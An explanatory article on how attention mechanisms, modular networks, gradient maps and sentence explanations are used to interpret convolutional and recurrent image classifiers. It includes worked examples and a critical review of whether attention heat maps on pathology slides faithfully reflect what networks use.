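# How attention, modular networks and feature identification explain convolutional and recurrent image classifiers

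## Image classifiers and the ways of explaining them

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as "bird", "truck" or "deer". The accurate ones are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. The network outputs only a score for each label. Anyone with access to it can read its weights and intermediate values, but there may be millions of them, and nothing indicates what each one means. A birdwatcher given the label "Downy Woodpecker" cannot tell from the label alone which part of the photograph led to it, or whether the bird affected the result.

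Researchers have tried to explain image classifiers in several ways. Attention methods show which parts of an image a network selected or weighted heavily. Modular networks split the work among parts whose outputs a person can read. Feature identification determines what individual units in a network respond to. Much of this work began with convolutional and recurrent networks, and it is hard to follow without knowing how these networks turn pixels into a label.

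### From a photograph to a class score

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses an input of this size. A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours has 75 weights. The network places the filter on one corner of the photograph, multiplies each of the 75 values under it by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and stores the sum. Then it shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down (32 − 5 + 1), so the sums form a 28 by 28 grid, called a feature map. High values mark places where the photograph resembles the filter's pattern. Six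 filters give six feature maps, and each filter with its map counts as one unit, or neuron.

A fixed rule then sets every negative value to zero, and a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. That leaves six maps of 14 by 14. The second layer's filters run over these maps instead of over pixels, so they detect combinations of the first layer's patterns. Each value in the second layer also depends on a larger patch of the photograph, 14 by 14 pixels compared with 5 by 5 in the first. First-layer filters often learn edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours, as Li and colleagues show, while deeper ones tend to learn larger structures such as eyes or letters and are harder to visualise.

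Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a feature such as a beak should be recognised wherever it appears in the image. A network that treats an image as a plain list of numbers lacks these assumptions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out that such a network would do just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way and it were retrained. Because convolution slides a filter across the image, each value in a feature map also corresponds to a location in the image. Several explanation methods rely on this to draw a heat map, which colours each part of an image by its supposed importance to the output.

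At the end, the network flattens the last set of maps into one list and computes a weighted sum of it for each label, with different weights for each. These sums are the class scores. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that

P(bird) = e^S(bird) / (sum of e^S over all labels).

With only three labels and scores of 5 for bird, 3 for aeroplane and 2 for cat, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training slightly adjusts all the weights, image by image, to raise the probability of the correct label, but no one specifies what each filter should detect.

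A recurrent network (RNN) works in steps and carries an internal state, a list of numbers, from one step to the next. In the simplest version

new state = tanh(W × input + U × old state + b),

where W, U and b are learned and stay the same at every step, and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. Text comes in an order that suits this scheme. An image does not, so the designer has to choose one. In *ReNet* (2015) the image becomes a grid of patches; one recurrent network runs up each column, patch by patch, and a second runs down it. Their joined states form a feature map, and a further pair of networks sweeps that map sideways. Each place then holds features of its own patch in the context of the whole image, and an ordinary classifier turns the result into class scores. Recurrent networks enter the explanation literature mostly in two other roles, however: choosing one region of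 an image to process at each step, and writing a sentence one word at a time.

Neither convolutional nor recurrent networks lead the field in 2026. Li and colleagues write that convolutional networks dominated from about 2012 to 2020 and that transformers took over in 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses learned attention weights to mix information from all the other patches into each one. Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), though sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters. Convolutional networks are still used where data are scarce or hardware is limited. In *Which Backbone to Use*, P and Sethi compared small pretrained networks on natural, medical, satellite and deep-space images and found that attention-based ones tended to do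 worse than convolutional ones after fine-tuning on small specialised datasets. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a modern convolutional network beat a transformer of similar scale on chest X-rays. State space models such as Mamba continue the recurrent approach, since they also carry a hidden state along a sequence. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) describes one vision model of this kind that scans the image forwards and backwards, much as ReNet did.

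### The gradient of a class score

Suppose the score for "bird" is 5.00, and raising the red value of one pixel by 0.1 increases it to 5.03. The ratio of the two changes, 0.3, is roughly the derivative of the score with respect to that value. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each of the 3,072 numbers in the small photograph. Backpropagation, the procedure used to find the weight changes during training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, without altering the pixels one by one.

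Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list into a picture. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any given photograph a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the gradient. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative among the three colours and displayed the results as a map. A small change to the brightest pixels would affect the score the most.

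They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their method erred on 46.4% of test images and the winner's on 29.9%, but the winner had trained with marked object positions and theirs only with labels. So the gradient carries information about where the object is. But it describes the effect of very small changes, and need not predict what would happen to the score if the beak disappeared.

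The same paper also used the gradient to generate images. The method starts from a blank image and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score of one class, with a penalty on large pixel values to keep the image within bounds. The result shows what the network associates with, say, a goose. The method raises the class score rather than the softmax probability because the probability can rise just because other scores fall. In the three-label example, lowering the aeroplane score from 3 to 0 raises the probability of "bird" from 0.84 to 0.95, even though the bird score is unchanged. Later methods take the gradient with respect to something other than pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for making heat maps, takes it with respect to a feature map.

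### DARPA's chart of deep explanation

The grouping into attention, modules and features comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define its goal as building systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They had in mind a user such as an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms. The programme assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha call its well-known graph of that trade-off "notional", meaning that it was sketched rather than plotted from measurements.

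DARPA envisaged three strategies: using models with a more readable structure from the start, inferring a simple model from the inputs and outputs of an opaque one, and "deep explanation", which meant altering deep learning so that a network learns more explainable features or can produce explanations. Gunning's programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), divided deep explanation into four boxes: "Attention Mechanisms", "Modular Networks", "Feature Identification" and "Learn to Explain". The last box shows a CNN joined to an RNN that generates a reason for the label.

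The chart lists six teams without assigning them to its boxes, which were more a sketch of promising ideas than a division of labour. The project descriptions still allow a rough match. SRI International worked on attention and module networks. The University of California, Berkeley, worked on neural module networks, which assemble a network out of parts to answer a question about an image. It also trained additional networks to explain existing ones, which is the idea in the fourth box. Raytheon BBN, with MIT and two other universities, worked on feature identification. Its system was to match single neurons with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, then use those concepts to justify the label "bicycle". The slide after the chart presents Network Dissection, MIT's method for naming what units detect. The remaining three teams fit the boxes less well. Charles River Analytics, for example,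 added and removed concepts in the input and built a causal model of the effects.

### Sentences as explanations

The example in the fourth box labels a photograph as a Downy Woodpecker on the grounds that it shows "a black and white bird with a red spot on its crown". *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. A convolutional classifier, 84% accurate on a collection of 200 North American bird species, supplies image features and a predicted species to a recurrent network, which writes a sentence word by word. The recurrent network is trained to predict the words that people used to describe the same photograph. This alone yields sentences that are true but could fit many species, such as "a white bird with grey wings", so training also rewards wording specific to the correct species. The reward is the probability that a separate classifier,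 given only the finished sentence, assigns to that species. Picking a word is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the training samples whole sentences and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward.

The sentences became more specific. When they were compared with reference sentences for all 200 species, the right species ranked 13th on average, against 24th for a version without the species label and the second signal. Two experienced birdwatchers, who ranked five versions on 91 images, also put the full method first, but only by a slight preference, since its mean rank was 2.78 and no preference would give 3.

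The serious objection is that nothing in the sentence-writing network's training compares its sentence with the computation that produced the prediction. The network receives the predicted species as an input, so it could learn that Downy Woodpeckers have red spots and mention one every time. Hendricks and colleagues found that their method left the spot out for a second woodpecker photograph, which showed no red spot, while a version given only the label still mentioned it. But when they paired a photograph of a cliff swallow with the wrong label "painted bunting", the sentence mentioned colours that the bird did not have. For the follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks, Hu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the earlier model's sentences on 2,000 images, and only about half were correct in every phrase. A second network that checked each phrase against the image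 raised the share to about 60%.

A sentence can describe the image correctly without showing how the classifier reached its decision, since the classifier may have relied on something else, such as the tree bark. The 2016 paper aims only at "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits the output, and not at "introspection", which explains how a network arrived at its output. Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, call the resulting explanations "post-hoc rationalizations".

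### Faithful, plausible and other distinctions

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. The red spot is a plausible reason for "Downy Woodpecker" whether or not the classifier responded to it. If the classifier had relied on the bark, a heat map centred on the bark would be faithful, but most people would think the explanation method was faulty. Asking people which explanation they prefer therefore measures plausibility, while measuring faithfulness requires an experiment on the network.

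A post hoc explanation is produced after training, from a network that was not designed to explain itself. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues and the woodpecker sentences are both post hoc. Post hoc methods work on existing classifiers and don't reduce their accuracy, but the explanation is a separate computation and may diverge from the one it describes. With a built-in explanation, the network has to compute its answer through the part that a person reads, as in a module network, where each part has one assigned job. This limits how far the explanation can diverge from the computation, but a part can still come to carry information that its name does not suggest.

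A heat map explains one decision about one photograph, whereas the synthetic goose reflects the network as a whole. DARPA wanted both. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented at the briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) asked for explanations of individual decisions and for an understanding of overall strengths and weaknesses. One kind of explanation does not automatically provide the other. A hundred convincing heat maps of woodpeckers may not reveal that the classifier fails on woodpeckers in snow, and knowing that a unit detects red spots does not show whether it affected the label of a particular bird. Researchers test that by ablation, which means switching the unit off or covering the spot and checking whether the class score changes.

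## A recurrent network that chooses where to look

A convolutional network applies its filters to every part of an image, so finding out which parts mattered requires a separate method. With hard attention, the network selects one region at each step, processes it and leaves out the rest, so the sequence of selected regions records what the network took in. Soft attention, by contrast, averages information from all regions using learned weights. Mnih, Heess and colleagues introduced the best-known hard-attention network, the Recurrent Attention Model (RAM), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014). They wanted to save computation and cope with cluttered images, not to explain the network's decisions. *Saccader* (2019), which presents a successor to RAM, also credits hard attention with "interpretability by design".

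### From one glimpse to the next

RAM takes a fixed number of glimpses at an image, the first at a random location. A location is a pair of coordinates, with (0, 0) at the centre of the image and (−1, −1) at the top left corner.

The glimpse sensor cuts out a small square patch around the location. It can also cut out larger patches around the same point, each twice as wide as the last, and shrink them to the size of the smallest. For example, patches 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide contain 432 values in total after shrinking. Together, the patches show the centre in fine detail and the area around it more coarsely, roughly as the human retina does.

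The glimpse network converts the pixel values into 128 numbers and the two coordinates into another 128, then merges them into a single list, g_t. It needs the coordinates because the same short horizontal stroke may be the top of a 7 or the base of a 2.

The core is a recurrent network with a state h_t of 256 numbers, which it updates after every glimpse:

h_t = max(0, W × g_t + U × h_(t−1) + b).

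This state is RAM's only memory of earlier glimpses. The location network uses it to compute a pair of coordinates, then draws the next location at random from a bell curve centred on them, with a fixed spread. Because the draw is random, RAM also tries nearby locations during training. After the last glimpse, a softmax classifier turns the final state into a probability for each label.

### Training the choice of location

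The glimpse network, the core and the classifier learn by ordinary backpropagation from the correct label, but the location network cannot. Backpropagation needs the derivative of the error with respect to the location, which measures how the error would change if the glimpse moved very slightly. This fails for the location network because the location is drawn at random based on the network's output, and because the pixels in the patch change abruptly. A tiny shift leaves the same pixels in the patch, while a slightly larger one swaps some of them for others. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) notes that most hard attention has this problem.

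Mnih and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a trial-and-error rule from reinforcement learning. The network takes its glimpses and outputs a label, and the reward R is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then shifts the weights θ in the direction

(R − b_t) × ∇_θ log π(l_t | history),

summed over the glimpses and averaged over many runs. Here π is the probability density that the location network assigned to the location l_t, given everything up to that step. Its gradient is the change of weights that would make the same choice more likely. The baseline b_t is a learned prediction of the reward.

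Suppose the baseline is 0.7, the bell curve is centred on a horizontal coordinate of 0.20, and the draw gives 0.30. If the label is correct, R − b_t is +0.3 and the centre moves towards 0.30. If it is wrong, R − b_t is −0.7 and the centre moves away. Without a baseline, a wrong label would change nothing, and every correct label would make the drawn locations more likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update the same, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the draws, but it makes the updates less noisy.

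The reward comes only once, at the end of a run, so training makes all the glimpses in a successful run more likely, including the useless ones. These errors cancel out only over many runs.

### Results on handwritten digits

Mnih and colleagues first tested RAM on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each glimpse covered a single patch of 8 by 8 pixels, about a twelfth of the image. With one random glimpse, RAM misclassified 42.85% of the test digits. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses, 2.7% with three and 1.29% with six, then rose slightly to 1.47% with seven. A plain network with two fully connected layers misclassified 1.35% when given the whole image.

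They then placed the digits at random positions in larger images, and in the hardest tests added fragments of other digits as clutter.

| Test | Network given the whole image | RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Centred digits, 28 × 28 | 1.35% (fully connected) | 1.29% (6 glimpses) |
| Shifted digits, 60 × 60 | 2.31% (convolutional) | 1.86% (6 glimpses) |
| Shifted digits with clutter, 60 × 60 | 7.83% (convolutional) | 5.23% (8 glimpses) |
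| Shifted digits with clutter, 100 × 100 | 16.51% (convolutional) | 10.83% (8 glimpses) |

RAM did better than the convolutional networks on cluttered images, which fits the idea that it skips irrelevant regions, but those networks were very small, with a single layer of filters.

The fall from 42.85% to 1.29% does not show how much choosing locations well helps, because six patches can cover up to 49% of a 28 by 28 image and Mnih and colleagues give no result for six random glimpses. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) compared learned and random locations using a newer network that takes four glimpses, the first always at the centre. On artificial images of one digit among five letters, its accuracy was 99.4% with learned locations and 90.6% when they trained and tested it with random ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the figures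 were 68.5% and 63.7%. When they gave the learned locations to the network trained on random ones, it reached 66.3%. About half of the gain on photographs therefore came from more informative locations, and the rest from training the network together with its choice of locations.

### What a path of glimpses can explain

In the examples Mnih and colleagues show, RAM's glimpses move to the digit, explore the area around it and mostly avoid empty space and clutter. When the glimpses are plain 8 by 8 patches, pixels outside them had no effect on the label, a guarantee that no gradient map can give.

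The guarantee is weaker when the sensor covers more of the image. For the 100 by 100 images, RAM used four patches, the widest 96 pixels across, so a glimpse near the middle took in almost the whole image at low resolution. FoAViS samples the image up to its far side at every glimpse. Hassler and colleagues point out that Saccader computes features for the full image before selecting among them. A drawing of the path usually marks only the sharp centre of each glimpse, so the network appears to have used less of the image than it did.

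Even where the guarantee holds, the path does not show which features inside a glimpse influenced the classification. A glimpse at a woodpecker's head includes the beak, the eye and the red spot together. Separating their effects requires a further test, such as ablation.

The path also doesn't show when the network settled on the label. RAM computes both the next location and the label from the same state, and *Pre-training Attention Mechanisms* (2017) notes that this makes it hard to analyse the quality of the glimpses separately from how the network processes them. The state might already determine the label after two glimpses, and the path would still include the other four even though they didn't affect the label.

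A less obvious problem is that the choice of location can itself carry information about the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this problem for text classifiers in which one part selects a passage and another predicts the label from it. The selector may implicitly settle on a label first, then pick whichever passage will lead the predictor to output that label. Something similar could happen in RAM, because its glimpse network receives the coordinates as well as the pixels. If an early glimpse suggested a zero, the location network could send the next one to the top left corner, and if it suggested a six, to the top right. The classifier could then tell the digits apart by the coordinates, even if both corners were blank. Mnih and colleagues report no test for this, but one could blank out the pixels of the later glimpses, keep their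 coordinates, and count how many predicted labels stay the same.

Different training runs also produce different paths. Hassler and colleagues trained their network three times from different random starting points, with almost the same accuracy each time. Given identical earlier glimpses, two of these networks placed their next glimpses at least a fifth of the image's width apart on average. A path is therefore specific to one trained network, and other places in the photograph could also have supported the label.

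### AdaptiveNN

According to *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026), hard attention was largely confined to simple tasks such as digit recognition until 2019, when Saccader reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaptiveNN, a more recent design from Tsinghua University. AdaptiveNN first processes a shrunken copy of the whole image. A large convolutional network or transformer then processes one sharp patch at a time and adds the resulting features to an internal map of the scene, near the position they came from. One small network proposes the next location. Another predicts how much the error would fall if more patches were processed, and AdaptiveNN stops when this prediction drops below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces computation without retraining.

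The training method is based on RAM's. Backpropagation trains the feature extraction and reinforcement learning trains the choice of locations, but the reward is now the drop in classification error after each glimpse, so useful glimpses receive more reward than useless ones. Wang and colleagues also tried two methods that make the choice of location differentiable. Neither did noticeably better than fixed policies such as random sampling.

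AdaptiveNN greatly reduces the computation needed to classify an image. On ImageNet, the transformer DeiT-S uses 15.5 billion arithmetic operations per image to reach 81.6% accuracy, and AdaptiveNN matched it with 2.86 billion. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the number of operations fell from 12.1 to 3.37 billion. The biggest reduction, 28-fold, was in recognising speed-limit signs, which take up a tiny part of road scenes measuring 960 by 1,280 pixels. That test was small, with 648 validation images.

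Wang and colleagues also present the glimpses as explanations, with pneumonia as their main example. They trained AdaptiveNN on chest X-rays from a collection of about 30,000, labelled only as showing pneumonia or not. It separated the two groups better than a conventional network did, and its glimpses "align closely" with the cloudy areas that radiologists had outlined. The main text includes example images of this alignment but no measurement of the overlap. The initial glance at the whole X-ray also feeds into the label, so even when a glimpse lands on the diseased area, a clue elsewhere, such as a hospital's marker, may have contributed.

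A glimpse-based classifier can also do well without learning where to look. Berreby and colleagues pretrained their own transformer on a billion glimpses with random positions and zoom levels. After fine-tuning, it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, a record for this type of network. If the locations are random or set by a fixed rule, the path still shows which parts of the image the network received, but the locations don't reflect anything the network has learned.

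### Comparison with human gaze

Wang and colleagues also claim that AdaptiveNN's glimpses resemble human eye movements. This resemblance would make the glimpses more plausible as explanations, but not more faithful, because two observers can look at the same beak and draw different conclusions from it.

Their first test used a collection of photographs for which about 60 people per image had recorded where they looked. AdaptiveNN, trained only on ImageNet, placed three glimpses on each photograph. Wang and colleagues computed the probability p that people's gaze points fell inside the glimpses, and scaled it as

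score = (p_AdaptiveNN − p_random) / (p_one person − p_random).

The score measures how closely glimpses match the crowd's average gaze. Random glimpses score 0 and glimpses placed according to one person's gaze score 1. AdaptiveNN consistently scored above 1, which is possible because any single person deviates from the average.

In a second test, 39 judges saw pairs of image sets with marked glimpses and had to pick the set that came from a machine. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but they spotted random glimpses at least 80% of the time. However, the "human" glimpses were sampled from the crowd's combined gaze map rather than from one person's path, so the test provides little evidence about the order in which people look at things.

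Both tests use random glimpses as the baseline, which is a weakness because people tend to look at the middle of a picture, where photographers usually put the subject. A network that merely favours the centre will therefore seem more human than one that looks at random.

Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, measured the size of this effect. They compared recordings of people's gaze on small photographs of ten kinds of object with a policy that looked at the exact centre twelve times in a row. One common measure, dynamic time warping, adds up the distances between two gaze paths after aligning them in time, so lower is better. The centre policy scored 702, and a policy that stared at a corner scored 2,024. They also trained a descendant of RAM with many different patch sizes, and its best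 score was 784, worse than the centre policy's. Another measure is higher when the glimpses land where people's gaze was densest. On that measure the centre policy scored 1.145, and none of the trained versions that the paper lists exceeded 0.435.

Pan and colleagues then devised a likeness score that subtracts the centre policy's result and adds a small bonus for human-like movement. The most accurate version of their network classified 65.31% of the images correctly but scored only 0.006. The most human-like version scored 0.029, with an accuracy of 58.50%. Both versions received a sharp patch of 8 pixels, but the more human-like one also received a blurred view of the surroundings. Even this version did worse than the centre policy on the two measures above, so its positive score depends on the other parts of the formula. Most of the results come from a single training run per version.

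The experiment did not include AdaptiveNN, so it casts doubt on the measures but does not refute Wang and colleagues' claim. Wang and colleagues compared AdaptiveNN with fixed rules for placing glimpses, which scored between −0.1 and 0.4. If one of those rules favoured the centre, this result is evidence against centre bias as the whole explanation. The judges had no such comparison, because their alternatives were human, machine and random.

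The same three researchers studied the conflict between accuracy and likeness further in *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026). EVA is a glimpse-based network with a convolutional feature extractor and two added mechanisms. One widens the random spread of the next location when the prediction error is changing, and the other controls how much each new glimpse affects the label. With the extractor alone, accuracy was 69.99% and the centre-corrected likeness score was −0.023. With the two mechanisms but no extractor, accuracy was 62.41% and the likeness score was 0.057. The full network scored highest on both measures, with 79.77% and 0.064, and RAM scored lowest on both, with 62.27% and −0.041. A more accurate network therefore need not be less human-like. These results rely on the same likeness score as the earlier experiment, so they do not check it independently.

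Hassler and colleagues compared their network's gaze movements with people's. Like people, the network tended to avoid places it had just visited and moved horizontally or vertically more often than diagonally, but it made longer jumps and favoured the centre less. The preference for horizontal and vertical movements disappeared when they trained the network on the artificial images of a digit among letters, which suggests that the preference comes from the layout of photographs. A network and a person can therefore move their gaze in similar ways because they are looking at the same kind of picture, even if they process it differently.

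## Attention weights on slides of tissue

Unlike hard attention, soft attention includes every part of an image, and its weights add up to one. But a region's weight does not necessarily reflect how much that region affected the output. This matters most in pathology, where researchers routinely present attention weights as heat maps of the tissue that led to a diagnosis.

### Soft attention in captions and classifiers

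Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, used soft attention to write captions for photographs. As with the woodpecker sentences, a recurrent network writes the words from the features of a convolutional one, but here each location i in a grid over the photograph has its own list of features, a_i. Before word t, a small network computes a score s_ti for each location from the features there and the recurrent network's current state. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights give an average:

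α_ti = exp(s_ti) / (sum of exp(s_tj) over all locations j)

z_t = sum of α_ti × a_i over all locations i.

The recurrent network chooses the next word using z_t, its own state and the previous word. Because the average changes smoothly with the weights, ordinary backpropagation can train the whole system. Xu and colleagues also built a hard version, which uses the same weights as probabilities to draw a single location and has to be trained with REINFORCE.

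In their examples, the weights for a noun often concentrate on the object it names. But two design details weaken these maps as explanations. The recurrent network's initial state comes from a plain average over all locations, so information from the whole photograph affects the caption regardless of the attention weights. Training also includes a penalty that pushes each location's weights to sum to about one across the caption's words, so some of the attention on a patch of sky may come from this penalty and not from the word.

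Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, put soft attention inside a classifier. A classifier has no previous word to guide its attention, so they used g, the list of whole-image features from which a convolutional network normally computes its class scores. In one version, they score each location by multiplying its features by g entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax and averaging follow as before, and the network computes its class scores from the weighted average alone instead of from g. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, their best version had an error of 22.97%, compared with 30.62% for a standard network. They had also added convolutional layers and moved the pooling steps, so attention may not account for the whole gain.

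This design removes the unweighted route that the caption network had, although g still influences the weights. It also produces several maps for one decision if attention acts at several depths. For a photograph of a climber, the map from the lowest of three layers highlighted the rocky surroundings, the middle map highlighted the harness and equipment, and the highest map highlighted the central figure.

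### From patches to a diagnosis

A pathology slide holds a thin slice of stained tissue, and a scan of it can contain billions of pixels, too many for a convolutional network to process at once. Software therefore cuts the scan into small patches. Medical records usually give one label for the whole slide, such as "tumour", without marking where the tumour is. Multiple-instance learning trains a network on data like this, where each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label.

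Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, combined the patches by soft attention. A convolutional network turns each patch k into a list of features h_k. A small network with learned constants V and w then computes the weights:

a_k = exp(w · tanh(V h_k)) / (sum of exp(w · tanh(V h_j)) over all patches j).

The weights give one list of features for the whole bag, called the pooled vector,

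z = sum of a_k × h_k over all patches k,

and a final layer turns it into a prediction. In the simplest case this is

P(tumour) = sigmoid(c · z + b),

where c and b are learned and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Ilse and colleagues tested the method on small tissue images, such as 58 breast images cut into 672 patches each. Later researchers applied it to whole slides, which averaged about 10,000 patches each in one set of experiments. They usually take the patch features from a large pretrained network and train only the remaining steps.

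To draw a heat map, Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights,

a'_k = (a_k − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight),

and multiplied each patch by its rescaled weight, so that the patch with the highest weight appeared at full brightness and the one with the lowest appeared black. The practice has changed little. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) also rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 within each slide, and *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) places a map coloured from blue to red beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour.

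Rescaling hides how uneven the weights are. If the weights of 10,000 patches range from 0.00009 to 0.00011, the network is weighting the patches almost equally, but the map has the same range of colours as one where a single patch has almost all the weight. For the same reason, a red patch on one slide may have a much smaller weight than a blue patch on another.

Ilse and colleagues reported "a substantial matching" between their maps of colon tissue and the patches that contained epithelial cells, the type from which colon cancer develops. They judged the match by eye. The task also made a match likely. An image counted as positive exactly when it contained epithelial cells, so an accurate network had little else to rely on. In practice, a diagnosis can depend on many features of the tissue.

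### What a weight leaves out

With the simple final layer above, the score c · z splits exactly into one contribution per patch. Call c · h_k the evidence of patch k. Its contribution is then its weight times its evidence. Suppose a slide has only two patches:

| Patch | Weight | Evidence for tumour | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

The heat map shows A at full brightness and B in black, but B supplies the whole score. Removing B lowers the score from 1 to 0. Removing A raises it to 5, because the weights must add up to one and B then gets all the weight. A therefore lowers the score by taking weight from B, whereas a doctor would infer from the map that A raises it.

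Training does not prevent this, because the network learns from the label of the whole slide. The weight alone does not determine how much a patch contributes, since it is multiplied by the patch's evidence. A weight of 0.4 with evidence of 2.5 contributes 1, as does a weight of 0.2 with evidence of 5.

The weights also do not show whether a patch counts for or against a tumour, because the exponential function makes them all positive. If B's evidence were −5, the score would be −1, which would favour "no tumour", but the map would look the same. When a network distinguishes between two types of lung cancer, it uses the same weights to compute both scores, so a bright patch may support either type.

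Many networks put further layers between z and the score, so the score no longer splits exactly into contributions from each patch. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that patches with low attention can contribute substantially in these networks too. One remedy is to display the evidence from each patch alongside its attention weight. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (2021) describes a network for dental X-rays that produces one map of patch weights and another of patch predictions. The network's design also makes it possible to calculate exactly how much removing a given patch would change the overall prediction.

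### Tests on digits and slides

*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) first tested attention maps on bags of handwritten digits, where the correct explanation is known. In one task, 4, 6 and 8 counted as positive and 5, 7 and 9 as negative, and a bag belonged to class 1 if it contained more distinct positive digits than distinct negative ones. The attention network classified these bags almost perfectly. The paper then measured how well each explanation method ranked the supporting digits highest and the opposing digits lowest. Attention scored 0.45, barely above the 0.42 scored by random numbers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, scored 0.91. Feeding the network one digit at a time and using each output as the explanation scored 0.89.

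On real slides no one knows the correct explanation, so they removed patches in order of their supposed importance and tracked the network's prediction. If the order is faithful, the prediction collapses early and the area under its curve is small. For the attention network, the average areas were:

| Task | Random order | Attention | One patch at a time | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
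| Telling two types of lung cancer apart | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Detecting papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck tumours | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Detecting a TP53 gene mutation in lung tumours | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention did better than random order in three of the four tasks, so the weights contain some information about what the network used. It came closest to the best method in finding tumours, where the label depends on whether one kind of tissue is present. It did much worse in telling the two lung cancers apart, as expected, since the weights do not distinguish between classes.

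Attention weights have no sign, so they can hide whether a region counts for or against a class. In one case, the network wrongly classified a head and neck tumour as HPV-negative. The LRP map showed evidence for the virus along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist found a high density of immune cells along the border, which is a known but not universal indicator of HPV. The attention map did not separate the two areas. Scoring each patch alone also failed, because every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for HPV even though the whole slide scored close to 0.

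*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, extended the comparison to six explanation methods, ten datasets and three types of network. It found attention maps unfaithful "in almost all cases". The best results came from LRP, single patches and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a neutral input to the real one. The ranking of the alternatives to attention is less settled. In the 2024 tests, integrated gradients did no better than random order on three of the four tasks when the network was a transformer. The newer study used different patch features and a somewhat different transformer. It concluded that the best method depends mostly on the task and the type of network.

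A network can also classify slides almost perfectly while its attention map misses the tumour. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) compared several networks on the lymph node slides, where pathologists had marked the tumours. They measured classification by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one. They also scored how well the attention weights ranked tumour patches above other patches, where 100% is a perfect ranking. A transformer had an AUC of 99.9% but a patch-ranking score of only 28.2%. The attention network of Ilse and colleagues had an AUC of 98.7% and a patch-ranking score of 93.2%. One plausible reason is that a transformer mixes information between patches before weighting them, so a patch with a high weight may hold information from tissue elsewhere on the slide.

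### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text had already argued over the same question. A recurrent text classifier with attention gives each word a weight, and many papers displayed these weights to show which words mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with gradient-based measures of importance across a range of language tasks and found that the two were frequently uncorrelated. They also kept the rest of a trained network fixed and searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones but left the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to justify presenting one set as the reason for that prediction.

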